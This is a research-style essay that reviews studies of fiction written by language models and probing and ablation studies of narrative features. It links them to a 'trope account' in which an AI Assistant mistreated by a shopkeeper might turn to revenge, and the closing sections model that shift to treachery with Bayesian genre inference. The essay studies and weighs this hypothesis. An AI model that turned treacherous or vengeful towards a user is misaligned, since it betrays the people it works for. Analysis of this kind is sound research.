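Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write half of their synopses from each film's opening situation and genre, with the names changed. Annotators labeled 14.6% of the human stories as a gradual fall ("riches to rags"), but only 1.3% of GPT-4's. They labeled 9.3% of the human stories and 1.7% of GPT-4's as "Oedipus", which also ends in a fall. Gradual rises were more common in GPT-4's stories, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% of the human ones. "Man in a hole" was the most common arc in both groups, but it accounted for more than half of GPT-4's stories.

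GPT-4 placed the first three turning points about where the screenwriters did, but it placed the major setback and climax earlier. Tian and colleagues noticed that the model often introduced these events briefly and resolved them quickly. One annotator complained that the characters make a plan and "everything goes according to plan", or they settle their conflicts by talking.

The emotional curves are consistent with this. GPT-4's main characters were happier and less agitated than the human writers' characters, and the gap widened in the second half. Tian and colleagues interpret the lower agitation as a lack of suspense, but a calm character can be in a suspenseful scene. Sam Levine drives home without knowing there is a bomb in his car, so their method would score him as calm. The arc labels are better evidence because they come from people who read the stories. These results describe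 a model from 2023, and later models behave somewhat differently.

### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her declining home town. She revives it by organising a community event, and decides to stay. In many Norwegian stories, a village girl meets forest spirits who warn her about developers or bad weather, and she too rallies the community. In one story from Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the protagonist organises a festival and teaches them traditional dances.

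There are exceptions, such as Indian stories in which the main character leaves the village to get an education, though she often comes back. Real conflicts appear in softened form. The Palestinian stories clearly involve a conflict, but their characters mostly respond by standing firm with their community.

Rettberg and Wigers read the stories from four countries closely, sampled others and counted words across the whole set. They don't say what share of the 11,800 stories follow the plot, and they didn't give human writers the same request. A person asked for "a potential Norwegian story" might also think of fjords and village customs, so the request probably explains some of the emphasis on heritage. It explains less of the plot, since a story about heritage could as easily end with the village's decline.

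Rettberg and Wigers argue that language models amplify the most common patterns in their training text. If that were the whole explanation, a base model should already write mild, tidy fiction.

### Tidy endings in newer models

The largest comparison with newer models comes from Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from those prompts. With the originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

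To compare the stories, Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 study structured summaries of 600 of them and propose questions about how they differed, such as whether the main character's own choice resolves the plot. After removing duplicates, they had 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. A classifier then used the answers to tell human stories from model stories.

The difference between human and model stories goes beyond wording. Using only the 257 questions that don't concern style, the classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the two groups) of 93.2%. Always answering "model" would score about 45%, since five of every six stories are by models. When the researchers had clichés and overwrought passages edited out of 278 Gemini stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

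| Narrative choice | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The main character's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The main character is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

These gaps are substantial, but no single one is enough to identify a model's story. The classifier is accurate because it combines many of them. For example, if 101 independent choices each appeared in 60% of model stories and 40% of human ones, a majority vote would classify about 98% of stories correctly.

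The way the prompts were made probably widens some of the gaps. The human authors developed their own ideas, while the models received a premise that Gemini had extracted from the finished story. If the prompt leaves out a subplot, the model is less likely to add one. This objection applies less to the results about endings, because a premise usually leaves the ending open.

Tidy endings don't have to be cheerful. Russell and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings of the five models but also the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories tagged as bleak and oppressive. Claude's stories escalated the least and often closed with an epilogue, while GPT's often left reconciliations ambiguous. So newer models may not share the strong tendency toward happiness in GPT-4's synopses, but the tendency toward settled endings seems to have lasted.

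*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the main characters of 200 stories from a Reddit forum with those of 4,400 stories by smaller or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama. A model classified each character in eight ways, including whether the story answers all the questions about them by the end. Most of the human stories left something about the main character unresolved, unlike most of the model stories.

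This is a tendency, not a rule. Brei and colleagues report that only 3% of the prompts produced the same closure label every time. That figure presumably covers stories by several models, since three stories would share a label at least a quarter of the time even if their endings were independent. Either way, the same prompt often led to both open and closed endings. In science fiction and fantasy, only 59% of the models' main characters had a settled ending.

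The evidence about relationships is weaker. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) linked characters who appear in the same short passage of a science-fiction story and marked each link positive or negative by the mood of those passages. Its averages imply that about 47% of the links in human stories were positive, compared with 62% to 83% for four models from 2024. The models' characters were also more tightly connected.

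But two friends running from a monster would get a negative link, because the program scores the passage, not the friendship. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly has older books, so some of the difference may come from when the stories were written. The study supports the view that model fiction has a milder mood, but it is weak evidence about whether the characters like each other.

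### How similar the stories are

A model's stories could vary widely even if they tend to end tidily. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested how much stories vary by taking groups of three written from the same prompt and having a judge decide which of two had a narrative more similar to the third's. They used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, human stories of 200 to 300 words, and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Two human judges agreed 86% of the time on 100 of these groups. For the full comparison, a program compared summaries of each story's themes, actions and outcome, and its choices matched the human judges' 82% of the time.

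When a model wrote the reference story, a human story was closer to it than a model story only 9% to 17% of the time. More surprisingly, when a human wrote the reference, another human's story was closer than a model's only 31% of the time.

This can happen if models write near the middle of the range of human stories. If two human stories sit at −10 and +10 on a line and a model's story sits at 0, the model's story is 10 away from each human story, but the human stories are 20 away from each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly conclude that the leading models converge on an average narrative.

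Thennal D K and Hatzel also compared stories from OLMo 3 7B at different stages of post-training. The stories resembled one another least after training on demonstrations and became more alike after preference training. They left out the base model because its stories were incoherent and didn't keep to the word limit, so the comparison doesn't show whether the stories already lacked variety before post-training.

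### The same stories before and after post-training

Li, Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem in *Narrative Flattening* by having the models continue existing stories. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories and 330 amateur stories after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the text. Four versions of OLMo 32B then wrote five continuations from each cut: the base model, and the model after training on demonstrations, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning. Each continuation had a human counterpart in the rest of the original story.

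They made three kinds of measurement. The first was how unevenly a story changes topic. A program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and computed:

```
unevenness = standard deviation of the distances / average distance
```

Steps of 1, 1, 1 and 3 give an unevenness of 0.58, while four steps of 1.5 give 0 because they are equal. The second measurement was how many sentences mainly express conflict, surprise or curiosity, or no particular emotion. The third was how much the style varies from one story to another. The results for the *New Yorker* stories are below.

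| Measurement | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style (human authors = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

The base model already changed topic more evenly than the human authors, which accounts for about a third of the finished model's gap from them. But the base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the finished model wrote less than half as much as they did. Variation in style also fell from far above the human level to about half of it. So copying the most common patterns in the pre-training text, which Rettberg and Wigers's explanation would suggest, can't fully explain why the finished model's fiction is mild.

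Li and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that post-training left the model further from human emotion than the base model. Conflict went from 27 percentage points above the human level to 12.5 below it, and surprise or curiosity from 12 above to 8 below, so both ended up closer. Neutral sentences went from 16 points too few to 16 too many, so that gap stayed the same size.

Three other model families show a similar drop. On the *New Yorker* stories, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 55% to 68% of the sentences by their base models and 33% to 39% by the post-trained models, compared with about 41% for the human authors. Post-training seems to overcorrect, but only slightly in these families.

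The stage responsible is harder to identify. The base model received only the story so far, while the later versions received it in a chat with an instruction to continue, so the first step changes both the training and the format. The later steps are easier to compare. Variation in style fell from 0.84 after training on demonstrations to 0.49 after preference training, and the unevenness of topic changes fell from 0.089 to 0.081. Reinforcement learning then changed very little. This matches what Thennal D K and Hatzel found with the smaller OLMo, and it fits the earlier suspicion that preference data helped make lighthouses common in model stories.

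Li and colleagues didn't measure story arcs or classify endings, so their results don't show that post-training removed unhappy endings. The amounts of sadness and warmth stayed fairly steady after the demonstration stage, and a story can end in grief without any conflict. Asking people to label the arcs of the same continuations would show whether falling arcs disappear at the same stages as conflict does.

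The finished model also adapted little to the story it was continuing. Even when given much of a tense literary story, it wrote a continuation with about as much tension as it gave an amateur one. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the *New Yorker* and the two amateur collections when humans wrote them, but by only 3.3 points in the finished model's continuations.

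### Asking for a different plot

If a model rarely writes unhappy endings because it doesn't know how they work, asking for one shouldn't help much. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for each of the seven arcs by name, describing the character's situation at the start and end and specifying the number of major rises and falls.

| Requested arc | How it ends | GPT-4 wrote the requested arc |
|---|---|---|
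| Man in a hole | Well | 71% |
| Icarus | Badly | 67% |
| Oedipus | Badly | 64% |
| Rags to riches | Well | 57% |
| Double man in a hole | Well | 54% |
| Cinderella | Well | 33% |
| Riches to rags | Badly | 33% |

GPT-4 succeeded about 55% of the time with the three arcs that end badly and 54% of the time with the four that end well, although Tian and colleagues conclude that it struggles with negative plots, among others. Its trouble with "riches to rags" must have a cause other than the unhappy ending, perhaps that a steady decline with no reversal is hard to sustain. The overall success rate is low, but the annotators often disagreed about arcs, so even a skilled human writer might not score close to 100%.

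Requesting specific arcs therefore recovers part of the range found in human stories. "Riches to rags" and "Oedipus" together made up 24% of the human stories and 3% of GPT-4's. If someone requested these two arcs as often as people write them, GPT-4's success rates imply that the requests would produce them in about 11% of all stories. That is much more than 3%, but less than half of the human share.

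Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that GPT-4 could invent better turning points when asked than it did by default. They had it write an outline and then a story, either with no further guidance or with instructions to include a point of no return, a major setback and a climax. They defined these terms but left GPT-4 to invent the events. Readers ranked three versions of each story for suspense. The version with GPT-4's own turning points came first 48% of the time, a version with setbacks and climaxes written by people 46%, and the plain version 8%.

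Asking only for variety works less well. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and told them to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but model stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. Raising the randomness of word choice helped the OLMo version trained only on demonstrations but made little difference after preference training.

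This doesn't contradict the results from GPT-4, because "end in ruin" specifies what to write and "be different" doesn't. The test also measures only which of two stories is closer to the reference, not how close, so the results would stay the same if every story became twice as different from every other.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* that models write repetitive plots because they don't understand narrative functions. Ma and colleagues adapted Propp's system to Chinese web novels, with 34 functions that include the "golden finger", a special power or advantage that the hero receives. When they asked seven models to find the functions in a few passages, the best accuracy was 0.364.

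The recognition test covers only ten functions in passages by two authors, which is too little to support that conclusion. It also tests labelling, so it doesn't show whether a model can use the functions in a story. GPT-4's success with its own turning points is better evidence about what a model can write.

### Happy endings and the servant's revenge

Stories written by models usually have much milder endings than the revenge that the trope account predicts the shopkeeper's Assistant will move towards. That prediction is based on how a novelist might end the story, but a model's predictions depend on its own training. If the model continued the conversation the way gpt-4o-mini continues stories about village life, the shopkeeper would talk things over with the Assistant and apologise, and the shop would hold a community evening.

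A defender of the trope account could reply that fifty messages of cruelty matter more than a model's default, but there is only limited support for this. GPT-4 wrote "Oedipus" 64% of the time when asked to and almost never otherwise, but the shopkeeper never asks for a tragedy. OLMo is a closer comparison because it had to take its direction from the story so far. Even when given between 40% and 90% of a *New Yorker* story, it wrote less than half as much conflict as the story's author had.

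A preference for happy endings makes revenge less likely, but a preference for endings that resolve the plot doesn't, because a revenge plot is resolved once the steward has ruined his master. If newer models mostly prefer resolved endings, as Gemini's bleak but neatly resolved stories suggest, their fiction gives less reason to doubt the trope account than GPT-4's did.

Mild endings also make the account harder to test, because an Assistant following a story of reconciliation would stay polite and keep doing the bookkeeping, just as it would if it weren't following a story. A turn towards revenge would distinguish the two cases. A base model may be more likely to produce that turn, but it has no settled Assistant character, so the result wouldn't show that the Assistant character produced by post-training can change.

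## Narrative representations inside models

Researchers can't tell from polite replies alone whether an Assistant is following a story, but they could examine what the model computes before it writes. A few studies have done this with ordinary stories and found internal signs of whether a story contradicts itself, how story-like a text is, and what kind of event comes next. They did not find signs of any particular plot.

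### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which later layers build on. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them, so researchers train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property of the text from the list. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

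```
score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + ... + b
p(the story contradicts itself) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 2 and −1, and training has set the weights to 1.5 and 0.5 and b to −1. The score is then 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few dozen training stories perfectly by luck, so only its accuracy on other stories counts.

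An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden state, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. An intervention can remove something that is already there (ablation) or add something (steering). Almost any large change makes a model's writing worse, so an intervention needs a comparison, such as removing the same number of parts at random.

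### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models register contradictions in stories. They used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 from a psychology study of reading and seven that they wrote with help from Claude. The stories in each pair differ only in a passage before a target sentence. In one pair, Tim puts on old jeans, which makes no sense if the earlier passage has him going to a formal restaurant.

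Researchers trained separate probes on the hidden states at the end of the target sentence and at the end of the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the target sentence | Probe accuracy at the story's end | Rating, coherent version | Rating, incoherent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
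| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The probes were at least 80% accurate at the target sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. They can't have relied on the sentence's wording, because it is identical in both versions. With only 50 stories, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

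The lower accuracy at the end of the story could mean that the model no longer represents the contradiction, or that the information remains in the hidden states of the target sentence, where the model can still retrieve it. A probe on the last token can't distinguish these two possibilities.

Ratings from four of the six models barely separated the two versions. Asking for "true" or "false" instead of a number didn't help. The reasoning models sometimes reported contradictions that weren't there. Qwen3, for example, flagged it as odd that a man exercised before and after his walks. De Langis and colleagues conclude that models register incoherence internally without reliably reporting it. But the probes had an easier task, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and applied them at the right sentence. There are also no human ratings for comparison, and a reader might take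 off only a point or two for one slip in an otherwise sensible story.

### Character and setting

De Langis and colleagues also report that models were more sensitive to conflicts with a setting, such as Tim's jeans, than to conflicts with a character's traits, such as Mary's cheeseburger. If so, models might rely more on general knowledge about restaurants than on the story's description of Mary.

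One measure was the perplexity of the target sentence, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token. For Llama 3.1 70B, a conflict with the setting raised perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3, and a conflict with a trait raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. Both increases are close to a doubling, which means the average token became about half as probable. Across the six models, perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.9 for settings and 1.8 for traits, which suggests that the models were about equally sensitive to both. The probes were more accurate for settings, but those results come from only 10 setting pairs and 15 trait pairs.

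Revenge on the shopkeeper would conflict with the loyalty the Assistant has shown for fifty messages. These results suggest that this loyalty would make a hostile reply less probable, unless the shopkeeper's cruelty explains the Assistant's change in behavior.

### Contradiction or surprise

The probes may have detected unexpectedness rather than incoherence. De Langis and colleagues point out that a contradictory event is also unexpected, and good stories contain many unexpected events that contradict nothing. Separating the two would require a third version of each story, in which something surprising but possible happens.

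A sentence can also be unexpected just because its words haven't come up before. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on short Dutch texts. In one text, Megan eats a yellow pear but doesn't eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple, which is incoherent because she hadn't eaten one before. But all ten models gave "apple" lower surprisal here than in an equally incoherent text that hadn't mentioned apples. People's eye movements show a similar effect.

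Takmaz and colleagues then switched off 25 attention heads in a small Dutch model. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. This changed the surprisal of "apple" when the earlier text had mentioned an apple, even one that Megan didn't eat, but not when it hadn't. So the model uses these heads partly to match words, and not only to track what happened.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

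A single number in a hidden state, or a single neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of learned patterns, called features. It has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, but only a few are active at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common version of the training penalty:

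```
hidden state ≈ constant + z1 × d1 + z2 × d2 + ...
penalty = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths z)
```

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each z is how active that feature is on this token. The first part of the penalty increases with reconstruction error, and the second keeps most z values at zero. Researchers or a language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

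Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution from the model's hidden state. For example, if the hidden state is (3.0, 1.2) and the feature has a strength of 2.0 and a direction of (1, 0.5), its contribution is (2.0, 1.0), so ablation leaves (1.0, 0.2). The rest of the model then runs on the altered hidden state.

### Finding the parts that respond to stories

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used this method to look for parts of a model that contribute to narrative. (Three of the four researchers also wrote the survey that describes Grimes's tale generator.) They studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, all base models, in five steps:

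1. They took 13,530 five-sentence passages from 18 genres, ranging from fairy tales to legal contracts. Three language models rated each passage from 1 to 5 on agency (whether it follows one or two central characters), event sequence (whether one could put "then" between the events) and world (whether a reader can imagine being there). The average is the passage's narrativity.
2. They recorded how active each attention head, neuron and feature was, on average, in each passage.
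3. They selected every part whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. This gave 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of the total in each case.
4. They ablated all the selected features together and measured how much worse the model predicted another 394 passages, which people had rated. They did the same for the selected neurons and heads.
5. They repeated the ablation with ten random sets of the same size.

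Removing the selected features hurt prediction more for passages with higher narrativity. The rank correlation between narrativity and the increase in the prediction penalty was 0.83 to 0.86 in the three models, compared with 0.01 to 0.07 for random features. Removing neurons gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.84. Removing the heads had little effect, with correlations of −0.01 to 0.27.

This result is partly expected, because the features were chosen for being more active in stories, and ablating them therefore removes more from stories than from contracts. It still shows that the model uses these features, since removing unused ones would do no harm. But a feature for the past tense could pass the same test, because stories use the past tense more than contracts do.

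### Stories without the narrative features

Liu and colleagues next gave Gemma and Llama 900 short requests in pairs, such as one for a story about a teacher and one for an explanation about a teacher. Two other models rated the results. The table shows the average change in rating, on the 1-to-5 scale, for stories and explanations combined.

| Model and features removed | Agency | Event sequence | World |
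|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, selected | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma, random | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama, selected | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Llama, random | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

These are large drops. Ablation also left 12.7% of Gemma's responses and 14.1% of Llama's repetitive or nearly empty, about twice the rate from ablating random features. Excluding these responses hardly changed the results.

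They also sorted the features by the dimension each correlated with most and removed one group at a time. When they asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it normally wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. With the agency features removed, it instead explained that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem.

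The feature groups didn't correspond neatly to the three dimensions. In Llama's stories, removing the agency features lowered the event rating by 2.02 points, while removing the event features lowered it by 1.59, although the two groups were almost the same size. Removing the world features lowered the event rating more than it lowered the world rating. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models represent narrative mainly through characters. The event rating may also have fallen because a passage with nobody in it has few events to rate.

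### Story endings, science questions and false answers

Ablation also affected tests with right and wrong answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after subtracting the effect of random ablation. The first four rows come from a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Story endings, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Story endings, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
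| Story endings, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Story endings, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| Questions about personal stories (CosmosQA) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Truth over common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Replies faithful to given facts (FaithDial) | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Replies supported by a source (BEGIN) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The models became worse at choosing story endings but showed no comparable loss on science questions. The positive figure for Gemma means that random ablation did more harm there than removing the narrative features did, not that the model improved.

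The story-ending and science tests differ in format as well as subject. For story endings, the model's score depends on the probability of a whole narrative sentence, while for science questions it depends on the probability of one letter. Models also answer the questions about personal stories with one letter, so these are a better comparison with the science questions. The models lost more on them than on science questions, but much less than on story endings. Some of the larger loss on story endings may therefore come from poorer prediction of narrative sentences in general, and not from poorer knowledge of what happens next.

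The features came from English passages, but removing them from Gemma also made its choices worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. In Llama, the effect was clear only in English. Removing selected attention heads from Llama did make its choices worse in the other three languages, so its narrative processing may depend on different parts of the model in different languages.

The last three rows test the idea that a model's false statements are partly storytelling to fill gaps in its knowledge. If so, removing the narrative features should favour true answers. It did on the test of misconceptions, but both models began only slightly above the 22.6% expected from guessing. It had no clear effect on the test of supported replies, and Gemma got worse at preferring faithful ones. All three tests compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they don't measure how often a model would make something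 up.

### What the features respond to

Some of the selected features have labels about punctuation. One Gemma feature labelled "punctuation and sentence endings" has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, far above the threshold. This may be because stories tend to have shorter sentences than contracts and scientific abstracts, and so more full stops. Other labels fit better, such as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences" for an agency feature in Llama. Automatic labels can be wrong, so a feature labelled as punctuation might also respond to something else.

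The random sets match the selected ones in number but not in activity. Only about 100 of the roughly 16,000 features in each layer of Gemma are active on a given token. A random set of 2,529 features spread over 26 layers therefore has, on average, fewer than one active feature per layer. The selected features are probably active much more often, so removing them changes more. The small effect on science questions is some evidence against general damage, but random sets with matching activity would be a fairer comparison.

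The results also apply only to whole sets of features. Removing 1,211 features together doesn't show what any one of them does, or whether removing a few dozen would have had the same effect. The models are small and had no training as assistants, so the study can't show whether these features affect an Assistant's replies.

Most importantly for the trope account, narrativity only measures how story-like a text is. A revenge story and a reconciliation story can both score 5 on all three dimensions, and five sentences rarely contain a whole plot. A model could therefore have all these features without having any that distinguish one plot from another.

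### Predicting the next kind of event

A model's internal states contain some information about later parts of a story before the model writes them. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that probes could predict which character a model would choose for a story before it wrote the word. Accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again near the word.

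*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models internally represent upcoming story events. Four post-trained models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". A GPT-6 model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each one for changes within a character, between characters or in the outside world. Probes then used the models' activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

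For the next event, the probes had an average precision of 0.64 to 0.75 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.43 to 0.47 for giving every event the same score. They stayed above that baseline for at least four events ahead. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far, made by a separate model. The probes on the hidden states clearly beat these predictors only for the next event. For later events, the probes may have relied on what the story had already made likely. If two characters are quarrelling, for example, a change in their relationship is a reasonable guess.

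They then steered two of the models by adding the probe's direction for social events, meaning changes between characters, to the hidden state throughout a story. In OLMo, a moderately strong push raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24. In Gemma, strong pushes in either direction lowered the share and often produced broken text, even though Gemma's probes were the most accurate of the four. So an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that adding its direction will control the story. OLMo's result shows that adding the direction changes its stories, but not that OLMo uses the direction when it writes without steering.

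### Looking for a coming reversal

A social event could be a betrayal, a wedding or an apology, so these probes don't identify a plot either. No published study seems to have found or looked for a representation of a specific arc, trope or upcoming reversal, though a short search could have missed one. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) examined features associated with narrative structure in a model they had trained to write books. But that model writes a plan, including the story arcs, before the prose, so a feature for an arc might only reflect the plan.

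A direct test could use stories about mistreated servants that stop before the plot turns. Researchers would have the model continue each story many times and record how often the servant takes revenge. They would then train a probe to predict that frequency from the model's hidden state at the stopping point, using stories about stewards in great houses, and test it on stories about ships' cooks and office clerks. The stories would need to contain similar amounts of cruelty, or the probe could succeed by detecting cruelty alone. The probe would also have to outperform a predictor given only the text.

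The researchers could next ablate the probe's direction. If revenge then fell from 40% of continuations to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 40%, the model would be using that information to continue the plot. They could also apply the same probe to the shopkeeper's conversation. If the probe indicated a coming revenge while the Assistant's replies stayed polite and the model's representation of its own persona hadn't changed, the model would have recognised the plot without taking on the role.

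## Genre inference as a theory of persona shifts

According to the trope account, recognising a plot can change the Assistant's character. The most precise explanation is that a model infers a genre from the text and uses it to predict how every character, including the Assistant, will behave. This explanation adapts a theory that researchers developed for a different purpose.

### Predicting text from a hidden concept

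Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input without further training, an ability called in-context learning. For example, when GPT-3 is given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", its top prediction is "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to explain how training on ordinary documents could produce this ability.

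In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept that governs what tends to follow what. The concept behind short biographies, for instance, makes a nationality likely after a name and an occupation likely after a nationality. The concept isn't written on the page, so a good predictor has to infer it from the words. A model that predicted such documents perfectly would satisfy this formula (the paper has an integral instead of a sum):

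```
p(next text | text so far) = sum over concepts of
      p(next text | concept, text so far) × p(concept | text so far)
```

The last factor is the concept's posterior probability, which is its probability given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability (how common it is in training documents) times the probability of the text so far under that concept. The inference is implicit because nobody programs it. A model that has learned to predict the documents perfectly will make the same predictions as the formula, however it works internally.

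The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Each concept produces text through a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state emits a word and then gives way to another state with fixed probabilities.
- The language model has learned the distribution of training documents exactly.
- The examples in the prompt are independent of one another, with a separator such as a line break between them.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data.
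- The examples contain enough information to single out that concept, despite unnatural jumps such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

Xie and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. They also trained small models on artificial documents with five concepts. The models did better with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training documents had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts that weren't in the training data. If the theory carries over to genres, a model can infer only genres it has already learned.

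The hidden Markov assumption is the least realistic one for stories, because the current state must include everything from earlier text that still matters, and a threat in chapter one may matter in chapter thirty. The unnatural jumps are less of a problem for conversations, because a conversation resembles an ordinary document more than a list of unrelated examples does.

### Are real models Bayesian?

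The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) covers several refinements of the theory. Some researchers treat the hidden concept as a topic, some make less restrictive assumptions, and others describe in-context learning as a choice between competing models of the data.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, dispute the whole approach. They test a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. For example, in a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have results so far, a model could predict the result for patient 100 directly, or first make up results for patients 51 to 99. Averaged over many sets of made-up results, the second prediction should match the first, because made-up results contain no new information about the drug. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this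 property in some settings. Predictions were stable over short runs of made-up data but drifted over longer ones.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The formula can't be exact for these models, but it could still be a useful approximation for stories, since the experiments used simple artificial data. *AutoElicit* (2024) checks separately for each task whether a model's predictions match Bayesian inference. Nobody seems to have run such a check on genres.

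### A thriller in five turns

To get a theory of persona shifts, we can replace the concept with a genre, such as a thriller, an office comedy or routine business correspondence, and let the genre determine how characters tend to behave. Xie and colleagues don't make this step, but the formula keeps its form:

```
p(next turn | conversation) = sum over genres of
      p(next turn | genre, conversation) × p(genre | conversation)
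```

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model initially gives the shopkeeper's conversation a 1% probability of being a thriller about a treacherous AI. Each turn, meaning a message from the shopkeeper and the Assistant's reply, is three times as likely in such a thriller as elsewhere, so the odds start at 1 to 99 and triple with each turn. Suppose also that the AI's next reply is treacherous 30% of the time in the thriller and 0.1% of the time otherwise.

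| Turns so far | Odds of a thriller | Probability of a thriller | Probability that the next reply is treacherous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 14% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% | 21% |

The last figure is 0.71 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.001, or about 0.21. Treachery is now about 50 times as likely as at the start, even though every reply so far may have been polite.

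These figures are almost certainly too high, because tripling the odds each time treats every turn as independent evidence. Suppose that 60% of such thrillers have a cruel master and 20% of other conversations have a rude user. Suppose also that anyone who is unkind once is unkind in every message. The first unkind message triples the odds, since 60% is three times 20%. The next four don't change the odds, because an ordinary rude user would have sent them too. After five turns, the probability of a thriller is still 2.9%, and the probability of treachery is 1%.

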